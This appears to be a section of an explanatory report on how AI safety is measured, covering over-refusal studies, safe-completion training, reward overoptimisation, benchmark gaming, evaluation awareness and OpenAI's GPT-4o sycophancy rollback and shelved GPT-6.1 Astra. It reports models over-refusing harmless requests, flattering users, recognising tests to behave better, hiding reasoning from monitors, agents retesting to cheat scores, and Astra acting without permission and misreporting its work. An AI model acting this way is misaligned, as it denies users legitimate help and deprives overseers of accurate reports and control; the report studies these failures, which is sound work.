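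*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which produced models similar to A and B. Qwen3-8B, a small model, initially refused 73.6 percent of harmful requests and 11.8 percent of harmless ones. R2D, an existing safety method, raised these figures to 98.5 and 71.8 percent. The paper's own method gave 95.5 and 10.8 percent. On the 1,000 prompts in the opening example, the R2D model would wrongly refuse about 646 and the other about 97, although the R2D model's refusal rate on harmful prompts is three points higher.

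The new method uses a separate program that has learned to predict whether a safer model would refuse a request. Its predictions serve as an extra training signal, so the model being trained learns both when to refuse and when not to. Chen and colleagues tested their own method and may have tuned it more carefully than the methods they compared it with. Even so, the result shows that a model can refuse nearly all of a set of harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones than before.

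### Strictness and over-refusal across models

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found in *OR-Bench* that the models that blocked harmful prompts most often also tended to reject harmless ones most often. They had a language model write harmful prompts and reword them into harmless ones that a cautious model might still refuse. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, compared with 250 in XSTest, which had become too easy for newer models.

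The researchers tested 32 models on about 1,000 of the hardest harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones. They ranked the models by how many harmful prompts each rejected, then by how many harmless ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. The Claude models of the time were the strictest on both counts, and Mistral's models accepted most prompts of either kind.

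These results exaggerate how often ordinary users were wrongly refused, because Cui and colleagues built the hard set from prompts that several leading models had already rejected. A correlation across companies also can't show that stricter training makes a given model refuse more harmless prompts, though the experiments on refusal triggers support that. Newer models generally rejected fewer harmless prompts than older ones. Some of that decline was a trade-off against safety, since later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo also blocked fewer harmful prompts.

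Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) report a different pattern in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Across 21 models that anyone can download, they found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. If general strictness still governed both, the correlation would be clearly negative. They conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting how it handles harmful requests.

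That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that refused 41 percent of harmless prompts but still complied with 12 percent of harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.38. This would be a modest trade-off, but it could be chance in so small a sample.

Results for individual models are more informative than the correlation, and they show that the trade-off is real for some models but not inevitable. Llama 3 refused 11 percent of harmless prompts and complied with 0.3 percent of harmful ones. A Qwen 2.5 model of similar size did better on both, refusing 0.8 percent of the harmless prompts and complying with 0.16 percent of the harmful ones. A small DeepSeek model refused almost no harmless prompts but complied with 30 percent of harmful ones.

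The audit also suggests that a team might prefer refusal as a target because it is easier to grade consistently. Al Hasan and Biswas had two AI judges grade every answer. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama 3.1, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11 percent and the other at 1.12 percent. It is usually obvious whether a model declined, but deciding whether an answer would help someone do harm takes judgement, as does a security reviewer's assessment of how bad a flaw is.

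The audit left out closed commercial models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) included them among 52 models but tested only biology. Experts wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts, so severe over-refusal is now unusual in this field. Individual models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 percent of the dangerous prompts.

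Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate but answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9 percent of the dangerous prompts and answered at least 86 percent of the harmless ones, so many researchers would find it more useful although it ranks lower on refusal. The experts deliberately wrote many of the harmless prompts about subjects close to dangerous ones, and Sonnet 4.6's wrongful refusals were concentrated among those prompts, so it would refuse a smaller share of biology questions in general.

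Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two points. Training may not have caused the rise. None of the refusals in May came from the service that gives outsiders access to the model, but almost all of them did in July, so Google had probably added or changed a filter. A refusal rate from an outside test can therefore rise even if the post-training team has changed nothing.

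### What OpenAI rewarded instead

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI decided that refusal was the wrong thing to reward. The company had trained models such as o3 to judge from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. This worked for openly malicious requests but not when the user's purpose was unclear. In one case, o3 fully answered a question about igniting a material common in fireworks, then refused another prompt that asked for the same information.

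Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores the answer itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 if the answer complies with OpenAI's written policy, 0 if it seriously violates it, and something in between for a minor or borderline violation. Helpfulness is high if the answer does what the user asked, but also if it explains a refusal well and offers a safe alternative. With invented scores, four possible answers to a question about how car thieves work might compare like this:

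| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Broad overview of well-known methods | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Detailed instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for refusing would give the first two rows the same score and the overview zero. The new reward gives a low score to a bare refusal, even though it is perfectly safe, and zero to dangerous detail, however useful it is.

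OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model may therefore give the overview but not the instructions. It should still decline if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair shared the same design and all training except safety training, in which one model learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. The production pair was o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained with safe completions. Those two also differ in design, data and general ability, so comparing them is more realistic but can't isolate the effect of the safe-completion reward.

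The researchers gave each model about 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade four answers to every prompt. In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on prompts with an unclear purpose and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On a four-point scale, helpfulness rose by more than one point on malicious prompts and slightly on the others. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on unclear prompts and ten on malicious ones.

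Part of the rise in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes from the grading scale itself. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and safety advice a two, while a suitable alternative can get a three. A model that has learned to add safety advice to its refusals will therefore gain a point, whether or not anyone wanted the advice.

Human reviewers provide a better check. Three to five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote which. They didn't see OpenAI's policy, so they applied their own idea of what is safe.

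| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The two models in the controlled pair differ little in safety but a lot in helpfulness. Training for safe completion instead of refusal did not reduce safety by these ratings, and people preferred the resulting answers. Reviewers also gave the safe-completion model their lowest safety rating a third less often.

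The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader that had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. A refusal rate would not have shown this improvement because it counts vague and detailed unsafe answers as the same failure, much as BP's injury rate counted a death the same as a broken wrist.

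### What the new score could miss

Multiplying the two scores allows helpfulness to make up for a small loss of safety. In the car-theft example, suppose a fifth answer adds a few specific details, which raise helpfulness to 1 and lower safety to 0.9. It earns 0.9, more than the 0.8 for the perfectly safe overview. A training team could prevent this by giving no reward to any answer below a fixed level of safety, but it would then lose the gradual penalties that teach a model to keep its failures mild.

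There is weak evidence that this happened. On malicious prompts about illicit acts, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures are probably less severe, as one would expect from the formula. They did not test whether the formula was the cause.

The published tests cover illicit acts, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not self-harm, where a supportive reply matters at least as much as withholding dangerous detail. Like AILuminate, they grade single answers, not whole conversations. The automatic helpfulness score covers only answers that the grader rated safe. If a model answers the hardest prompts unsafely, those prompts drop out of its average, and the two models' scores then cover different sets of answers.

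A model might also learn to give everybody the same cautious overview. This would be safe and moderately helpful, but it would fail a nurse or engineer who legitimately needs more. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a test that could detect this problem. It uses harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests for roughly the same task, and checks whether the model adjusts the amount and kind of help it gives.

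Results from outside OpenAI are less favourable in at least one setting. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text. The GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completion, but it averaged only 7.9 percent. The figure may be low partly because success was defined differently, and Yuan and colleagues made no claim about images. Still, it suggests that the behaviour may not extend far beyond the kinds of prompt a team trained on, and a company would not discover this from its own text tests.

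### Who chooses what to train towards

The safe-completion study is the main evidence against the idea that AI developers will come to treat refusal as safety. A surrogating team would have kept raising the refusal rate. OpenAI's researchers saw that the rate was a poor guide, replaced it, and used the new reward to train a very widely used product. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar post-training research, which aims for explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. The two largest developers' system cards now report over-refusal or helpfulness alongside refusals.

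But it is unclear whether a production team made this correction. Saachi Jain, a co-author of the study, now heads safety at OpenAI, and the paper does not distinguish the work of people who train the released model from the work of people whose main job is safety. If safety specialists noticed the problem, the case is better evidence for keeping them close to training, as DORA recommends for security, than for letting the training team choose the target.

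OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make this change. Users notice a wrongful refusal immediately and may go to a competitor, so fixing over-refusal improved the product without making it less safe. In the multitask model, this is the easy case, in which work on one goal helps the other. A team would have much less reason to replace a target that made its model more popular but slightly more dangerous, and fewer users would complain.

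In all the training experiments, researchers chose the target and then measured its effect on the model. Xue and colleagues could pick the version that answers maths problems because they had decided in advance to test for wrongful refusals. Finding out which version a team picks under a deadline would require its training records, including the rejected versions and the scores its managers saw when they chose.

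## Whether benchmark scores survive being trained towards

When a post-training team spends weeks adjusting a model towards a target, the score will almost certainly rise. To learn whether the model's behaviour has also improved, the team needs a second measure that it did not train towards.

### A rising reward and a falling true score

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a separate program that has learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as training keeps raising that score. The models were from the GPT-3 series, so the figures are dated, but later work still builds on the experiment.

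Paying people to grade answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. The large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised a language model for a small reward model's score and recorded the gold score without using it in training.

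They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. If d is the distance between the new answers and the model's original ones (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence), the gold score follows these curves:

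best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d reaches 2.5 and returns to zero when d reaches 5, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results for n up to 60,000.

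Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and made the decline smaller. A penalty for moving too far from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

Ordinary noise in the small reward model's score could slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues mainly blame what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when answers are too long. The proxy diverged from the goal here even though nobody cheated or confused the two.

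The gold score was a model's output, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the answers people approve and the answers that serve them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Their results therefore don't show how much human feedback a team needs before it can safely train for longer.

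### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this happens across 26 chat models. The researchers combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, such as maths problems and exam questions, into one capability score, giving the most weight to the tests that best separated the models. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking, with 100 percent meaning an identical order.

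| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
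| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The tests of general capability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look much like more tests of capability. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A developer could raise those scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias test as a safety metric, although that part correlated with capability at 76.8 percent and the test's designers had included it only for comparison.

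The choice of formula can determine how closely a calibration score tracks accuracy. Suppose one model is 90 percent confident in each answer and right 90 percent of the time, while another is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives them 0.09 and 0.24 because it also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent, compared with only 20.1 percent for a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy.

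A benchmark whose scores rise with capability may still measure safety. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for its users, whatever made it more accurate. Ren and colleagues accept that some of these benchmarks may capture real safety properties, but argue that larger models will probably improve on them anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that scaling won't fix.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper, drew a different objection from a reader. More capable models also tend to be newer, and developers may have put more safety work into them, which could produce the same correlation. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal link and might not hold for later models. The correlations do show that a higher TruthfulQA score is only weak evidence that a safety team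 achieved anything.

Newer studies of agents find the same mix of results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that did better on two knowledge tests completed more retail-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers over long tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer, though capability alone did not make them reliably safe.

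Wang and colleagues also found that the R-Judge benchmark rewards models for always answering "unsafe". In the benchmark, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each is unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69. Five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

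A team told to improve "the safety score" would also find different things to fix depending on which benchmark it used. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B was the least likely to carry out harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4 percent of R-Judge's safe records as safe. A single number is therefore a poor summary of an agent's safety, though the difference in results doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid, because they test different behaviours.

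### Entering several versions and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena is a public scoreboard where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the operator let a few developers, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several model versions privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred.

In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, that lead means winning about 64 percent of votes. The researchers also entered several versions on the real scoreboard and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when its versions were identical or nearly so, which means part of the winner's lead is luck.

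Luck probably doesn't explain all 100 points. On average, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level, so luck alone would have to give the scores a standard deviation of roughly 65 points. If some versions really are better, users benefit when the developer releases the best one.

The operator replied that it invites every developer to submit more models, and that one developer's decision to run more tests doesn't make the ranking unfair to another. But even with equal access, the published score of a selected version will be somewhat too high unless the operator recalculates it from new votes.

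New votes would not correct for training aimed at the Arena leaderboard. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular there, and new voters would presumably ask similar questions. The audit is good evidence that developers select for a public score when the rules allow it. It is weaker evidence about safety work, because the Arena ranks models by what users like, and a high rank there brings a developer more publicity than a good refusal rate does.

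### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score overstates how safely it will behave in use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations where it has an incentive to, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, testers will see it misbehave 2 percent of the time. If further training raises recognition to 95 percent, that figure falls to 0.5 percent, although the rate in those real situations is still 10 percent.

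Training towards a benchmark could unintentionally teach a model to be careful only with prompts in the benchmark's style. That model will score as well on the benchmark as one that has learned to be careful in general. A held-out test that looks different from the benchmark helps distinguish the two, unless the model can recognise many kinds of test.

OpenAI checks Astra's written reasoning for signs that it recognises tests, but Astra has more control over that reasoning than its predecessor did. If Astra mentions graders less often, it may be recognising fewer tests or writing less about the ones it recognises.

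### Automated researchers and tests they could not see

Training towards benchmarks can still improve behaviour that the benchmarks don't cover. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the training work to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate evaluator.

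The agents optimised for three to five benchmarks per failure. They knew the benchmarks' names and their own scores but never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to another, held-out benchmark.

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench, which gives the model other incentives to deceive |
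| Jailbreaks | HarmBench and two parts of JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT, with an unfamiliar kind of attack |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection and two parts of Tensor Trust | InjecAgent, in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Text-adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, and InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI |

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much the method had closed the gap between the original score and a perfect score. Going from 60 to 80 percent, for example, closes half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these results, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although the ordinary average would be 53 percent.

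For all ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For almost every failure, they also appeared in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model invents new scenarios and talks to the tested model over several turns. Some held-out tests were easier to pass than others, because new games from the same collection are much closer to the training target than a new task with tools.

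The gains did not carry over to other benchmarks when the agents had only one to optimise. In one run, the agents closed 70.9 percent of the gap on a prompt-injection benchmark. On two benchmarks they had not optimised, the resulting model closed 2 percent of the gap on one and scored below the untrained model on the other. Three teams each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning models scored on average about the same as the untrained model on the other tests.

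A single benchmark also rewarded over-refusal. Among methods optimised for StrongREJECT, those that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 95.2 percent of the gap, compared with 43.1 percent for those they accepted. The same happened when agents worked on ten failures at once in a larger model. The highest-scoring submission reached 48 but refused too much, while the best submission that passed every check scored 21.6.

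The check on general ability was looser. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed because the check had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. Some of the methods that improved safety may therefore have made the models noticeably worse at ordinary work.

Further optimisation may also bring little real benefit. On deception, where a lower Petri score is safer, methods near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the winner did slightly better, with 2.1 against 2.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, too few to show whether the gains stop. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they found no clear fall in the independent score.

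Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favours the automated researchers because they could revise their methods after each score and the humans could not. The automated researchers' result was also the best of about 150, so it includes some luck.

In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65 percent on Petri, close to the released model's 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri, so the audit was no longer a held-out test. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased signs of evaluation awareness, but an AI judge looked for those signs in the audit conversations and could miss cases where the model recognised the test without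 saying so.

A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that retested the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The study also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had earlier reported in *A3* that an automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. The more pessimistic *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation leaves behind the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to notice, and that AI systems with similar training may make similar errors. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents, the monitors and the Petri auditor were all Claude models, so they could share blind spots.

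The agents were in much the same position as a production team whose tests come from specialists. People had chosen the benchmarks, set the limit on over-refusal and decided what to hold out, and the agents couldn't change any of these choices. The results support handing over the search for better training methods under those conditions, but they give no reason to let whoever does the training also choose the tests.

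### Keeping the reward and the test apart

The teams that optimised one benchmark never saw its questions, so secrecy alone would not have been enough. They needed several different benchmarks and a limit on over-refusal that the researchers had set before training began. A developer can also renew the proxy with fresh human feedback. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with new feedback for each, would add βd log k to the gold score. They did not test this, and they assume that α and β stay the same from round to round.

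Another safeguard is to withhold a model's written reasoning from the graders used in training, so that training does not directly shape it and developers can still read it for signs of misbehaviour. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to hide what the monitor detects instead of changing its behaviour. OpenAI said in September 2026 that automated graders do not see this reasoning during reinforcement learning.

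Such a separation can fail by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that graders saw recent models' reasoning during some training, and it presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models. The AI safety group Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood had discussed the matter with OpenAI staff and offered to review similar documents from other developers.

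## Two release decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings. It then relied largely on users' reactions to decide whether to release that version. The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

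OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Over the next two days, staff watched how people used the model, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

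In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention any doubts before the release. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had criticised the first as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

### A new reward for pleasing users

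During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

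Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, and some faults may appear only after they are combined. In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell an untested invention. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
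|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20 percent | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 percent | 0.64 | 0.72 |

If two changes each move 20 percent of the weight to approval, the frank answer still scores higher when staff test either change alone, but training with both changes rewards flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no weights or scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

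### What the tests and the testers found

OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure |
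| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that research part of the release process. It had tests for deception and hallucination (a model inventing facts), but used them more to track progress than to block launches. BP similarly counted leaks at Texas City but left them out of its bonus plan.

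The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up will probably earn more in a trial, whether or not its advice has improved. A user told that a risky plan is brilliant may also be pleased with the answer that day and regret it a month later.

OpenAI then had to decide whether some expert testers' doubts were reason enough to withhold an update with good scores. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

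The decision doesn't fit neatly into any of the three forms of displacement. OpenAI describes no attempt to manipulate the scores. It also isn't clear that its staff forgot the difference between the measures and the goal, since they discussed whether the testers' doubts should outweigh the numbers. But OpenAI followed the numbers, and later concluded that the testers had noticed a problem its metrics didn't measure.

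The testers' warning was weaker than it looks in hindsight. They hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it doesn't disclose how often testers had doubts about them. A manager had some reason to discount the warning if testers had similar doubts about four updates that turned out well, but ignoring it was much harder to defend if this was the only time they had doubts.

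It is also unclear whether these testers count as specialists. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who knew its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. They may have belonged to the team that built the update. OpenAI moved its Model Behavior team into post-training only later in 2025, so that transfer can't have caused the mistake. The episode is evidence that metrics can outweigh expert judgement at an AI developer, whichever team the experts belong to.

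Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI. Its admission that it overrode its testers is more credible because it was embarrassing. But OpenAI didn't say who made the decision or whether a deadline or a competitor's release influenced it. Outside analyses such as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) can't easily supply these details because they rely on public information.

### The rules OpenAI changed afterwards

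OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. This closes one gap, but the next unexpected fault may also have no test. More importantly, it promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on imperfect measurements or qualitative signals, even when user trials look good.

Under that rule, the testers' unease could have been enough to stop the April update. It is less clear whether it would have been, because the rule doesn't specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides. A manager who wants to launch can still judge that "slightly off" is not serious enough.

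OpenAI also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some updates, to add an early phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. Volunteers could explain problems that a thumbs-up rating doesn't show, such as the model agreeing with everything. OpenAI had said little about the April update because it expected the effects to be small, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

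### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. On 28 September, about two months after placing its safety teams under research leadership, it announced that it had shelved the release.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also objected to how the model told users about the work it had done.

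More detailed findings are public only through press reports. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had or hadn't done. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but the Journal didn't name the evaluations. They may resemble tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which examined whether that model obeyed restrictions and whether it misled users, for instance when its search tool was broken.

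These articles largely repeat the Journal's reporting, so their agreement adds little confirmation. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) instead credits the New York Times with reporting that the model had fallen short of safety standards. The reports don't give the scores, so "more deceptive" could mean a small increase or a large one.

OpenAI said that the shelved model was different from the one that got around its network restrictions during training on 20 September and reached a public chatbot.

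### Persistence and permission

Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect, showing less "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Jain also described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off.

Suppose a user gives an agent 100 tasks, 20 of which require a permission the user has not granted. A cautious agent finishes 70 of the other 80, gives up on 10, and asks for permission to do the 20 restricted tasks. A more persistent agent finishes all 80, completes 15 of the restricted tasks without asking, and asks about only 5. Its completion rate is 95 percent, compared with 70 percent for the cautious agent, but it had no authority to do 15 of the 25 extra tasks. If its report leaves out the missing permission, the user sees only the higher completion rate.

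A team rewarded for completed tasks would want to release the persistent agent. OpenAI evidently had tests that measured the downside, and it acted on the results. Before May 2025, it had mostly used its deception tests to track progress, but in September 2026 it cited misleading reports to users as one reason for holding back a model. The promised rule required this, although none of the reports establishes that OpenAI was following it.

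The decision is a counterexample to the strongest criticism of the July reorganisation, that safety staff inside a research organisation could not block a product. It doesn't rule out the weaker criticism that they would have less leverage, because a separate safety team might have stopped the same release, perhaps earlier.

The public also doesn't know who made the decision. The explanation from Jain, who leads specialists, suggests that their findings mattered, but the research leadership might have agreed at once or only after a long argument. If specialists ran the tests and argued for the decision, the episode is little evidence for leaving safety to the people who train the model.

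OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. Its models had breached Hugging Face and an Australian health database, and Altman had just backed calls for a slower pace of development, so releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been unusually hard to defend. But the timing was awkward for announcing a cancellation, because the company's annual developer conference was the next day. The cancellation still did limited harm, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. At the conference it upgraded Sol, its cheaper model, to version 6.1, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

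The 2025 decision was also harder. The scores looked good but some experts were uneasy, so stopping the update would have meant trusting judgement over numbers. In 2026 the reported test results were bad, and even a company that relies too heavily on its measures would stop a release in that case. The shelving therefore shows that OpenAI will act on a bad safety score, but not that it would now act on a tester's doubts alone.

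### The replacement seven weeks later

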